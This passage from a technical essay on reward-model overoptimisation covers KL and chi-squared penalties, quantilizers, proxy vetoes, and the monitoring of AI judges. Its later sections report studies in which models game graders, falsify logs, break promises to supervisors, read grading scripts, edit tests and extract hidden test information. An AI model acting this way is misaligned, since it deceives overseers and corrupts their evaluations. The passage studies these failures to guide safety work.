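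The assumption that preferences are unrelated to what is attainable is also doubtful. Marklund and colleagues note that people want oxygen because they evolved on Earth, which has it. And the bound applies only to objectives fixed in advance, so a system that keeps learning preferences while it operates doesn't need all the bits at the start.

No matter how few bits of information the designer can supply, some reward function of that size, lightly optimised, gives a better expected result than the best policy chosen without it. This result, sometimes called Goldilocks' law, requires only that policies which look equally good in advance sometimes differ in true value. The proof uses a reward function equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus independent noise, and limits the optimisation with a KL penalty. As the optimisation pressure rises from zero, the true value at first rises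 in proportion to the variance of true value among the policies that looked equally good.

The result is about what some reward function could do. Light optimisation against a particular one may still do harm, as with Wahi's proxy B, whose errors were not independent noise. The theorem also does not establish how much optimisation is safe, because calculating that requires the true rewards.

### Choosing a kind of limit

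Developers can restrict a policy in several ways. All of them use the ratio of an output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, but they treat that ratio differently.

| Limit | What it restricts | What the developer needs from people |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty or early stopping | The average logarithm of the ratio | The KL at which approval peaks, or the size and distribution of the proxy's errors |
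| Chi-squared penalty | The average ratio | The correlation between the proxy's scores and true reward |
| Quantilizer | The largest ratio | The cost of the starting policy's behaviour that the proxy doesn't measure |

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty gave the same gold score as stopping early at the same KL, so a developer who uses either still has to choose the KL. The inequality from the start of this section gives some guidance on that choice. If the proxy's errors on the starting policy's outputs follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, moving the policy by K nats raises the average error by at most s√(2K), which is about 2.5s for best-of-64. The developer can estimate s only from people's judgements, and would need a great many of them to check that very large errors are as rare as the bell curve implies.

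Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence, χ², which averages the ratio itself over the new policy's outputs and then subtracts 1. It rises much more than KL when a rare output becomes much more common. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, making one output in 10,000 score above 100,000 produced a KL divergence of only 0.0024, but the same change produces a χ² divergence of about 9 million.

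Their main theorem gives a guaranteed minimum for the gain in true reward. Let r be the correlation between proxy score and true reward across the starting policy's outputs, and measure both gains in standard deviations under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

This follows from splitting the proxy's standardised score into r times the standardised true reward and a remainder with variance 1 − r². A change in the policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most that quantity's standard deviation times √χ², so the remainder can contribute at most √((1 − r²)χ²) to the proxy's gain, and the rest must come from true reward.

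Wahi's proxy A is a good test. Its correlation with true reward under the starting policy is 0.93, yet if the developer optimises without limit, the policy always writes output e, and true reward falls from 0.31 to 0.10. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as ending up below the starting policy in this way. (Marklund and colleagues object that this gives no scale, since a policy can fall slightly below a good starting policy without doing any real harm.) The table applies the theorem to proxy A:

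| Pressure λ | Guaranteed true reward | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.40 |

The guarantee is highest at λ of about 7, where the true reward is 0.66, very close to its peak. The developer needs only r to find this point. A sample that missed output e would give an r of about 0.95 and lead to nearly the same choice. This is an advantage over testing the proxy's average error, because people only have to judge ordinary outputs and the χ² term accounts for the rare ones.

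The estimate of r must still reflect what people would endorse after careful thought. Random slips by raters lower the measured correlation, which makes the penalty stricter than necessary. The penalty is too weak if raters share a bias with the proxy, because this raises the measured correlation. If people change their minds, an old estimate of r no longer applies. The guarantee can also be too cautious to use. Laidlaw and colleagues constructed cases where some policy improves both the proxy score and true reward, but the guaranteed gain is not above zero for any policy.

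For an agent that takes many steps, they restrict how often it visits each state and takes each action, because small changes in its choices can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked similar to the starting policy, but the patient's glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. The true rewards, in thousands, were:

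| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy optimised without a limit | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −47.6 |
| Trained on true reward | −43.4 |

The advantage was much smaller for a language model that gives a single reply, where restricting states makes no difference. The starting policy scored 16.37, compared with 16.81 under the KL penalty and 16.94 under the χ² penalty. Scores under the KL penalty varied by about 0.27 between runs. These results use the best strength for each penalty, and finding it required the true reward. In the language model test, a larger reward model supplied that "true" reward, and the team found that a policy could exploit it too.

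### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a limit that doesn't depend on averages. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer, which ranks the actions that a starting distribution might produce, then picks at random from the top share q instead of taking the best. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If the starting distribution causes some average harm that the proxy doesn't measure, a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most 10 times that harm on average, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. Best-of-n has the same property with n in place of 1/q, but for the same worst-case factor a quantilizer picks higher-ranked outputs on average. With a factor of 10, the average pick is at the 95th percentile for the quantilizer and the 91st for best-of-10.

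The guarantee is useful only to someone who knows how much harm to expect from the starting policy. Suppose a developer wants fewer than one seriously harmful output in 1,000 from a 0.01-quantilizer, and the proxy can't detect the harm. The starting policy must then produce fewer than one in 100,000. To be 95% confident of that, people would have to examine about 300,000 of its outputs and find no harmful ones. With q = 0.1, they would have to examine about 30,000.

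*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also requires a limit on benefits the proxy doesn't measure. Suppose nine actions in ten have an unmeasured benefit of 100 and the tenth has an unmeasured harm of 900. The average is zero, so the starting distribution looks harmless, but if the proxy ranks the tenth action highest, a 0.1-quantilizer chooses it every time. The average stays at zero if the benefit and the harm grow in proportion, so without a limit on unmeasured benefits, the possible loss is unlimited.

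Carey also trained quantilizers on human demonstrations of three simple tasks, and they did better than an unrestricted optimiser on all three. A 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation of the demonstrations at making a simulated robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car up a hill and at pinball, the only task to which the guarantee applied. The trained agents only approximated true quantilizers, which may explain some of the shortfall.

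MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An agent that makes many decisions in a row has a similar problem. If it applies a 0.1-quantilizer separately at each of ten steps, a harmful sequence of ten actions can become up to 10 billion times as likely. Applying the quantilizer once to whole plans keeps the factor at 10, but people then have to judge the unmeasured costs of whole plans, which takes much longer than judging single actions.

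## Consulting the model or optimising against it

Quantilizers and KL penalties limit how hard a system searches for outputs that a reward model scores highly. People can also use a reward model with hardly any search, as when an editor uses it to predict which of two finished drafts readers would prefer. This is consulting the model, because nobody produced the drafts to score well on it. Generating 10,000 drafts and keeping the highest-scoring one is optimising against it. The reward model does the same calculation in both cases, and the only difference is how the drafts came about.

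Consulting the model and optimising against it differ in degree, and KL divergence measures both on one scale. By the best-of-n formula, picking the better of two drafts applies 0.19 nats of selection, and picking the best of 10,000 applies 8.2. In the earlier example with bell-curve noise, the chosen draft's score is too high by 0.4 on average in the first case and by 2.7 in the second.

The figure of 0.19 covers only the final choice. If both drafts come from a policy trained against the same reward model, most of the selection happened during that training. The larger of Stiennon and colleagues' final summarisers had already moved 14 nats before any of its summaries were compared. Small choices also add up. An agent that picks the higher-scoring of two options at each of 40 steps applies about 7.7 nats to the whole course of action, nearly as much as best-of-10,000.

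Selecting outputs for other reasons doesn't count as optimising against the model. If an engineer runs 10,000 programs, keeps the two that work, and asks a reward model which is easier to read, the engineer is still consulting it. Filtering with a second AI judge is a less clear case. AI judges tend to make the same mistakes, so a search for outputs that one judge likes is partly a search for the other's errors.

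### Asking until the answer is yes

Many systems use a proxy only as a veto, which looks like consulting it. An agent proposes a plan and carries it out only if the proxy passes it. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the agent's plans is good, and that the proxy passes 90% of good plans and 1% of bad ones. Out of a million plans, the proxy passes 900 of the 1,000 good ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 bad ones. An agent that proposes plans until one passes therefore ends with a bad plan about 92% of the time, although the proxy classifies about 99% of all plans correctly.

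More attempts don't change what a pass means. A plan that passes on the first attempt also has only an 8% chance of being good. They change how often the agent acts on a mistake:

| Attempts allowed | Carries out a good plan | Carries out a bad plan | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 98.9% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 9.5% | 89.6% |
| 100 | 5.5% | 61.0% | 33.5% |
| No limit | 8.3% | 91.7% | 0% |

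With one attempt, the veto can only remove plans, so it makes no plan more likely than if the agent acted without the proxy. With k attempts, a bad plan can become up to k times as likely. With unlimited attempts, every plan that passes becomes 92 times as likely, and the KL divergence is ln 92, or 4.5 nats, about the same as for best-of-250. A rule against acting without approval can therefore apply a good deal of optimisation pressure.

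Limiting the number of attempts reduces the damage but doesn't make an approved plan trustworthy. Its trustworthiness depends mostly on where the plans come from. If an experienced planner writes the proposals and half of them are good, a plan that passes the same proxy is good 99% of the time.

### Rules for the proposer

When attempts are few, the chance of carrying out a bad plan is roughly the number of attempts times the rate at which the proxy passes bad plans. In the example, a developer who accepts a 5% chance could allow five attempts. After that, the agent should stop or refer the matter to a human overseer. The developer has to estimate the rate from people's judgements of the kind of plan the agent proposes. Even if people identified 300 bad plans and the proxy rejected every one, the developer could be only 95% confident that the rate was below 1%.

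Resubmitting the same plan should also count as an attempt, since an AI judge can give different answers on different runs. If a bad plan had an independent 1% chance of passing each run, it would have a 63% chance of passing at least once in 100 runs.

Counting attempts can understate how strongly an agent has optimised against the proxy if the agent can see the scores. Suppose a plan has 20 details, each with two versions, and the proxy gives a point for one version of each, whether or not it makes the plan better. An agent that sees the total can change one detail at a time and find the highest-scoring plan in 21 evaluations. That plan is one in 2²⁰, so reaching it from a random start takes 13.9 nats of selection, whereas picking the best of 21 random plans applies only 2.1. A pass-or-fail verdict reveals at most one bit per attempt, which makes this kind of search much slower. If the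 agent learned only whether a plan had the top score, it would need about a million random guesses on average.

Revising a rejected plan raises a similar problem. People's work usually gets better when they revise it after criticism, but an agent that knows why the proxy rejected a plan may remove whatever triggered the objection and leave the fault in place. Suppose that after revision every good plan passes, but so do 10% of the bad ones. Only 1% of the plans that pass are then good, down from 8%. It seems reasonable to allow revision if a person, or at least a check that played no part in the revision, judges the new version.

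The largest change comes from feeding the proxy's verdicts back into training. Suppose the developer trains the agent to imitate the plans that passed, and it learns to produce exactly that mixture. About 8% of its plans are now good, up from 0.1%. But if the proxy gives similar plans the same verdict, it now passes nearly everything the agent proposes, including the 92% that are bad. The chance that a single attempt produces a bad plan that passes has risen from 1% to about 92%. The proxy is now useless as a veto on this agent, because the agent has learned to produce the kinds of bad plans that the proxy fails to reject.

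*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) makes the same distinction for any AI model (the helper) that helps to supervise another (the main system). The main system is more likely to exploit the helper if the helper supplies its training signal, or if the main system understands its own situation. It is less likely to do so if it pursues a goal that hardly depends on the helper's output. The likelihood also depends on the main system's abilities, including how much computation it can use to find an exploit.

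Developers can also break this rule without training on the scores directly. If they try 50 training set-ups and keep the one whose outputs the proxy scores highest, they have applied best-of-50 selection to the set-ups, so the proxy's score for the chosen set-up is no longer an independent check.

### Having a value and wanting a high rating

In the veto example, the agent proposes plans more or less blindly. An agent that wants high ratings would look for the proxy's mistakes on purpose. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in a series of essays that developers should not try to build such agents, even with a very good grader.

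Turner illustrates the argument with a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. He may behave the same at first in either case. But if he cares about her rating, he will find more ways to earn a high one as he gets cleverer, and some of them involve fooling her. For him to end up working hard, her judgement has to be right about every plan he can think of, since he will choose whichever one she rates highest. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and 10 options at each of 20 steps give 10²⁰ plans.

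This problem arises when training succeeds in producing what the developer intended, an agent that seeks high ratings. A more capable agent finds larger errors in the grader, so the grader has to improve at least as fast as the agent.

The boy who cares about working hard also evaluates plans and sometimes gets them wrong. In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, Turner argues that this is much less dangerous, for three reasons:

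- Values can be imprecise and still work. Turner describes a liking for sweets as thousands of small habits, such as reaching for a sweet on seeing one. Someone who lost a few of those habits would still like sweets.
- Values guide a person's search for plans, but the person isn't searching for whatever triggers the value most strongly. Someone choosing among three research projects might underrate one because of a bad mood, and would lose a little by it. The error stays small because nobody looked through a huge number of projects for the most misleading one.
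- An agent that can think about its own thinking has a reason to avoid fooling itself. If it wants diamonds, it can predict that dwelling on a plan designed to trick it would lead to fewer diamonds, and so it spends its time on something else.

Turner objects to the agent's aim, not to using a grader in training. When a developer rewards an agent for collecting a diamond, the reward changes the agent's weights, but this leaves open what the agent will want afterwards. Turner hopes it will want diamonds rather than the reward.

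Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that the same problem recurs where it is harder to see. Suppose a programmer wants an AI system to value diamonds. The system ends up valuing diamonds as it understands them, which may differ from what the programmer meant. It may then think it has found a clever way to make a great many diamonds when, from the programmer's point of view, it has exploited an error. This conflict seems absent only if the programmer is left out of the description.

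Rohin Shah, who also works on alignment, asked how the mother would instil the right value. She might get a boy who values challenging work, takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. In the diamond case, a developer might mistakenly reward a plan that produced pictures of diamonds, and the agent could then come to value the pictures and pursue them with all its ability. Shah also doubted that an agent is safer because it considers only two or three plans. Those plans didn't arise at random, so the agent's safety depends on the process that generated them, as does the distinction between consulting a model and optimising against it.

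Another critic pointed out that people have the kind of values Turner describes and still talk themselves into cults and destructive ideologies. Even a limited search is apparently enough for people to find bad ideas that their own judgement accepts. Turner agreed that such ideas might be more common than he had thought, but he did not think this was a defence of agents that actively look for them.

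A defender of Turner's view argued that an agent that seeks ratings needs both a grader it can't exploit and the aim of satisfying it, while an agent that values diamonds needs only the right aim. Shah replied that the two requirements are hard to separate. A developer has to evaluate the agent's plans accurately during training to avoid reinforcing the wrong thing, and a developer who can do that already has a good grader. Shah called this argument loose, and allowed that a grader might be accurate enough to instil a value but not to withstand an agent trying to exploit it.

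The disagreement is largely about the size of that gap. It may be large because, in training, people need good judgements only about what the agent actually does, and they can stop when something looks wrong. An agent that seeks ratings keeps searching after deployment and may become more capable as it does so. The gap may be small because reinforcement learning is itself a search for high scores. Reward models that slightly favoured lists produced policies that wrote lists half the time, even though nobody had built those policies to seek ratings.

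Turner's argument shows that wanting a high rating from a fixed and imperfect grader is a bad aim, and that more intelligence makes it worse. Whether developers know how to produce the alternative is left open. The replies show that a grader's errors can end up in an agent's values, though not that those errors would do equal harm there. Shah also saw an advantage in agents that refer to an evaluation, because they can follow it as it changes when people don't yet know what they want, and an agent with a fixed value can't.

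### Whether training produces a taste for reward

Turner's alternative requires that an agent can train on a reward without coming to pursue it. Two 2026 studies relevant to this requirement used checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The checkpoints came from reinforcement learning meant to increase the model's capabilities, before any safety training.

In March, OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Schoen and Nitishinskaya. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. Measured by an AI monitor that read the model's written reasoning, metagaming increased during training, both on alignment tests and on hard engineering tasks. On the alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model remarked that the task looked like an alignment test rose from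 2% to 20.6%, although the model had not trained on tasks of that kind. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming, because in a test where the model could falsify safety logs, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

A model can reason about a grader without obeying it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that metagaming is not harmful in itself, and in one test where it increased, the rate of misaligned actions showed no significant net change. The transcripts are hard to interpret, and a critical post, *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, disputes Schoen and Nitishinskaya's reading of them.

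The July study measured behaviour instead. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, defined reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards change what it does. If the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, a model that serves the developer and one that serves the grader behave identically. To tell them apart, the team changed the model's beliefs so that what the grader rewards conflicted with what the developer wants.

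The team fine-tuned the model on thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and internal memos, written as though certain facts were true. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would not have worked well, because models often identify such prompts as likely tests. The team trained one copy of the model on documents in which OpenAI's grader rewards one style of Python code and users prefer the opposite style, and a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. They then measured how much more often the model used a style when the grader rewarded it than when users preferred it.

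The grader and the users must have opposing preferences. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models inferred that the other parties shared it. A model that switched style might then have been trying to please the users.

The team used three choices of coding style that make little difference to quality, such as single or double quotation marks, and set four parties against one another in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. They fine-tuned 36 models for each of four checkpoints. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party was on the other side, though the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. Preferences between the other parties changed much less. This counts against the explanation that later checkpoints just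 absorb documents better, since that should have affected every pair.

The team then studied honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can finish the task only by using it. According to one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents said the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

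| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so the documents hardly made it less honest. It became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but reading that the company's leadership wanted honesty had little effect. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

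To check the method, the team trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most cases, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The team also measured two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in the other model, Kimi K2.5. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by the same team, notes that a model can learn a particular way of cheating without any general interest in reward. The larger shifts suggest that these models had learned something broader, because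 the documents never mentioned the ways they cheated.

The evidence is limited to one training run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. A low score would also be hard to interpret, since the method took a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably. But Højmark and colleagues cite compatible findings from another company. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes environments that are easier to exploit from harder ones, and does so increasingly over training. It also reported that suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward.

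Turner was right to separate receiving reward from wanting it, since the same kind of training left the early checkpoint much less sensitive to the grader than the late one. But more training on rewards made the model more sensitive to the grader, which counts against his alternative and is what one would expect if the sceptics are right that values are hard to instil this way. The results can't show why the model follows the grader. It might want approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that training could equally favour a model that wants to be deployed, whatever its reward, and a test built around reward might miss that.

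Later safety training reduced the behaviour but did not clearly remove it. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a test in which the user asks for one kind of number and a stray line of text hints that another kind earns the reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early one or the released o3. It sometimes did so even after a warning that people would review its reasoning, dismissing the warning as a bluff. In Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests on log falsification, metagaming appeared in 54.9% of the late checkpoint's samples and 2.7% of the released model's. The rate fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% on an impossible programming task, and it rose from 23.5% to 54.5% on a test that gave the model a reason to underperform. The researchers could not yet tell whether the large fall on log falsification meant that the model had better motives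 or had stopped writing its reasoning down.

These findings mean that the rules for consulting the model need to be stricter. Even if a developer hides the scores and allows only one attempt, the policy may produce an option designed to win approval, because it has learned from earlier training what graders tend to reward. It may also find information it isn't supposed to see. Some o3 checkpoints searched for the grading script and read it. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests. A reward model's approval is therefore more reliable when the options come from people, or from a model that never trained against that reward model or others like it.

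## Measuring the model against people over time

Fresh human judgements can show that a reward model has drifted, but a single agreement figure doesn't show why. If the model's agreement with people falls from 75% to 70%, the model, its inputs or people's views may have changed, and each needs a different fix. Evaluators can usually distinguish these causes by collecting four small sets of judgements on a schedule.

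### What to collect

1. Before deployment, set aside a few hundred items that people have judged and keep them out of all training. Rescore this anchor set regularly with the current proxy. The items and the stored judgements stay the same, so any change in the scores comes from the proxy.
2. Draw a random sample of current outputs, including ones the proxy rejected, and ask people to judge them. Their agreement with the proxy shows how well it fits the outputs it now has to score.
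3. Draw a separate sample from the outputs that the proxy scores highest. Exploited errors collect there and may be too rare to appear in a random sample.
4. Ask some raters questions that they answered months ago, with their earlier answers hidden. This shows whether the people have changed.

Raters should see the last three kinds of question mixed together, without scores, so that they don't treat the top-scoring outputs with special suspicion.

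Rescoring anchors takes no human time, and it is most useful for an AI judge that runs on another company's servers. In *QuantiBias* (2026), a Gemini judge changed some of its labels when the researchers rescored 150 answers a day later, having changed nothing themselves. The likely cause was an automatic update to the client software, which added about 520 tokens to each request. The team turned off automatic updates and rescored samples on a single day wherever a comparison spanned the update. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found that choices as minor as a prompt's wording could shift an AI annotator's results by 12 to 85 percentage points. A developer should therefore record the exact prompt, model version and client software along with the anchor scores.

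The random sample needs a human benchmark, because agreement also depends on how hard the comparisons are. Stiennon and colleagues found that the least proficient raters agreed with researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same trained policy, while the best raters agreed with researchers about 85% of the time on the easiest. As a policy improves, its outputs may become harder to tell apart, which can lower the proxy's agreement with people even without drift. If two or more people judge each item, the developer can check whether they also agree less with one another.

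*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a deployed system that uses this kind of benchmark. An AI judge decides whether to show users an explanation of a recommendation, revise it or drop it. Each week, people label about 300 explanations, spread across those three outcomes and weighted towards newer items. The team then scores the judge and each human rater against the majority label, and the judge passes if its score falls within the range of the human scores. It passed every week of a large online test, including on newly added titles. A difficult sample widens the human range, which keeps the difficulty from counting against the judge but also makes a real decline harder to see. If agreement started at 75%, a fall would have to be about 6 points or more for 300 judgements to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

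A reward model's scores can't separate good outputs from exploits when both score near the top of its range. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) compared 500 good responses with 500 exploits, all of which had scored above 0.85. The reward model gave the good responses an average of 0.91 and the exploits 0.89. GPT-4, reading only the text, gave them 0.78 and 0.34. The researchers chose the exploits for their high scores, so the reward model's two averages were bound to be close, but optimisation also selects exploits for their high scores.

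A developer can pair each output in the top-scoring sample with an ordinary output for the same prompt and ask people which is better. If the scores differ by 3, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring output 95% of the time. In practice they will choose it somewhat less often, because selecting for high scores favours outputs that the proxy overrates, so a shortfall alone is not evidence of a new problem. If people choose the top-scoring outputs less often than at the last check even though the scores have risen, that is a warning sign.

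Saved outputs from earlier in training help show when a problem began. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an AI agent searched training runs for reward hacking. In three successful cases, it surveyed the whole run, identified a suspicious habit, and compared outputs from before and after to narrow down when it began. In a fourth case, it looked only at the first and last checkpoints, which can show that something went wrong but not when. If a developer has 64 checkpoints and the habit persists once it appears, repeatedly halving the range finds the start in six comparisons. The successful cases mostly involved habits of wording or structure, and subtler exploits may need human auditors.

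### Whether the people have changed

Stiennon and colleagues checked for labeller drift by repeating the same kind of comparison in new batches, which tracked the average preference of whoever was working at the time. If that average had shifted, the cause could have been new labellers or existing ones changing their minds. Asking the same people identical questions distinguishes between these causes.

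Measuring the model against people over time doesn't remove the considerable noise in their answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) searched the public dataset PRISM for cases where one person gave different scores to an identical response. One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The analysis attributed only one of these cases, or 2%, to instability in a genuine preference. Repeating questions on which the rater first had a strong preference helps, because those answers were steadier in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

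The direction of the changes helps to separate noise from a change of mind, since slips should move about as many choices one way as the other. Suppose raters repeat 200 comparisons between a long answer and a short one, and change 64 of their choices. If 33 changes favour the short answer and 31 the long one, the raters are merely inconsistent. If 45 favour the short answer and 19 the long one, they have probably come to like long answers less, because slips alone would produce a shift this large towards short answers less than once in 1,000 times.

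### Reading the results together

| Anchor scores | Agreement on random outputs | People's preference for top-scoring outputs | Repeated answers | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Any | Any | Steady | The proxy has changed |
| Steady | Lower | Steady | Steady | The inputs have changed |
| Steady | Steady | Lower | Steady | The policy is exploiting the proxy's errors |
| Steady | Lower | Lower | Steady | Exploits have become common |
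| Steady | Lower | Any | Shifted one way | People have changed their minds |
| Steady | Lower, and raters agree less with one another | Steady | Steady | The comparisons have become harder |

Several causes can occur together. It makes sense to check the anchor scores first, because a change in the proxy affects its agreement with people in every other comparison. If the old version is available, the developer can run both versions on recent outputs that people have judged. Any loss of agreement that remains under the old version must have another cause. If people have changed their minds, the stored judgements on the anchors are also out of date. The developer can detect this without extra work by using the anchors as the repeated questions. A "steady" result means only that any change was too small for the sample to detect, or that the outputs have misled the raters too.

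### A stricter judge or a worse product

Many AI products have an AI judge that scores their outputs and an alarm that goes off when the average score falls. The alarm can go off because the product has got worse or because the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents a monitor to distinguish the two causes.

In Li's main set-up, a cheap judge scores every output and a stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores about 30% of them. After every fifth output, the strong judge also rescores one of 200 human-rated anchors, picked at random. The gap g is the strong judge's score minus the human rating, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The baseline g₀ is the average gap over all the anchors at the start. Changes in the product can't affect g, because none of the anchors come from the current stream.

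An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if someone runs it once, at a time chosen in advance. Running it once a week on fresh data for a year would give at least one false alarm 93% of the time. Li avoids this problem with a test that works like a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets, before each anchor, that the gap will be above the baseline. After the judge rescores the anchor, the gambler's money is multiplied by

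1 + λ(g − g₀)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen using only earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, g averages g₀, so the multiplier averages 1 and the gambler can't expect to gain. By a 1939 result of the mathematician Jean Ville, the chance that the money ever reaches 100 is then at most 1 in 100. This holds however long the betting continues and however often anyone looks. With five scoring criteria and bets in both directions there are ten gamblers, so an alarm set at 100 has at most a 10% chance of ever going off falsely.

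Li ran 60 simulated streams of 1,200 outputs for each condition, and any change came after the first 300 outputs. One set of streams used assistant answers and the other used summaries Stiennon and colleagues collected. The first real change was a new model version, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash, which raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the second, Li prompted the same judge to be stricter.

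| | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New version detected, with 200 anchors and one rescored every 5 outputs | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| New version detected, with 50 anchors and one rescored every 20 outputs | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| False alarms from the betting test when nothing changed | 3% | 3% |
| False alarms from a rolling test when nothing changed | 75% | 67% |
| Strict prompt mistaken for a worse product, narrow guard window | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
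| Strict prompt mistaken for a worse product, wide guard window | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

The rolling test, which Li describes as the usual industry practice, compares recent gaps with the baseline at the 5% level after every new observation. It raised alarms sooner, with a median delay of 130 outputs on the assistant answers, compared with 498 for the betting test. But in 16 of the 60 streams, its alarm came before the judge had changed. The betting test's perfect score probably also includes two false alarms out of 60 that happened to come before the change, since a separate comparison by Li, which seems to exclude early alarms, gives a detection rate of 97%.

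The poor result with 50 anchors is partly due to the length of the streams. Only 900 outputs followed the change, so the judge rescored an anchor about 45 times, compared with 180 times in the main set-up. With longer streams, a slower monitor might have caught the new version.

The strict prompt is the harder test of whether the monitor identifies the right cause. The new version raised scores, and the quality alarm responds only to falls, so the change could hardly have been mistaken for a worse product. A stricter judge lowers scores on both the product's outputs and the anchors, so either alarm can go off first. Li's rule attributes the fall to the judge if the anchor alarm goes off first, or if it follows the quality alarm within a set number of outputs, called the guard window. Widening the window from 50 outputs to 300 reduced the mistakes but lengthened the wait before a fall could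 be attributed to the product. With too few anchors, the quality alarm usually went off first. When Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and used 50 anchors, the monitor wrongly attributed the fall to the product in 48 of 60 streams of assistant answers and 58 of 60 streams of summaries.

The human ratings in this test never change, so they cancel out of the difference between the current average gap and the baseline. That difference depends only on the judge's old and new scores. A developer could therefore detect that the judge has changed without any human ratings, but needs them to find out whether its scores have moved closer to people's or further away.

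Comparing averages can also miss changes that cancel out. The new version lowered the average correctness score by only 0.008, yet it gave the same score as the old version on just 70% of the answers. Comparing each anchor's new score with its old one would reveal this. Li's simulations replay stored scores, so an unchanged judge always gives an answer the same score. A real judge's scores may vary between runs, so a developer should score the anchors several times at the start to learn by how much.

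A frozen anchor set has other limitations. It contains no examples of habits that the policy has learned since, so a reward model can pass every anchor check while the policy exploits it. It records only what people thought when they judged the anchors, so Li recommends asking them again periodically. If the judge changed only on, say, programming questions, averaging across all the anchors would dilute the change. If the judge and the product change at about the same time, Li's monitor reports only the judge's change, so the developer has to check the product again once the judge is fixed.

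### How many judgements it takes

The number of judgements needed depends mainly on how large a fall in agreement the developer wants to detect. The figures in the table are for a starting agreement of 75% and a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

| Agreement falls to | Judgements needed if the 75% is known exactly | Judgements needed in each of two samples, if not |
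|---|---|---|
| 72% | 1,300 | 2,700 |
| 70% | 480 | 990 |
| 65% | 120 | 260 |
| 60% | 56 | 120 |

For the middle column, the formula is

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

where p₀ is the old agreement rate and p₁ the new one. Halving the fall roughly quadruples the number of judgements. The last column is usually the relevant one, because the original 75% was itself an estimate from a sample. A developer who expects to monitor for years can save effort by measuring the starting point very thoroughly once.

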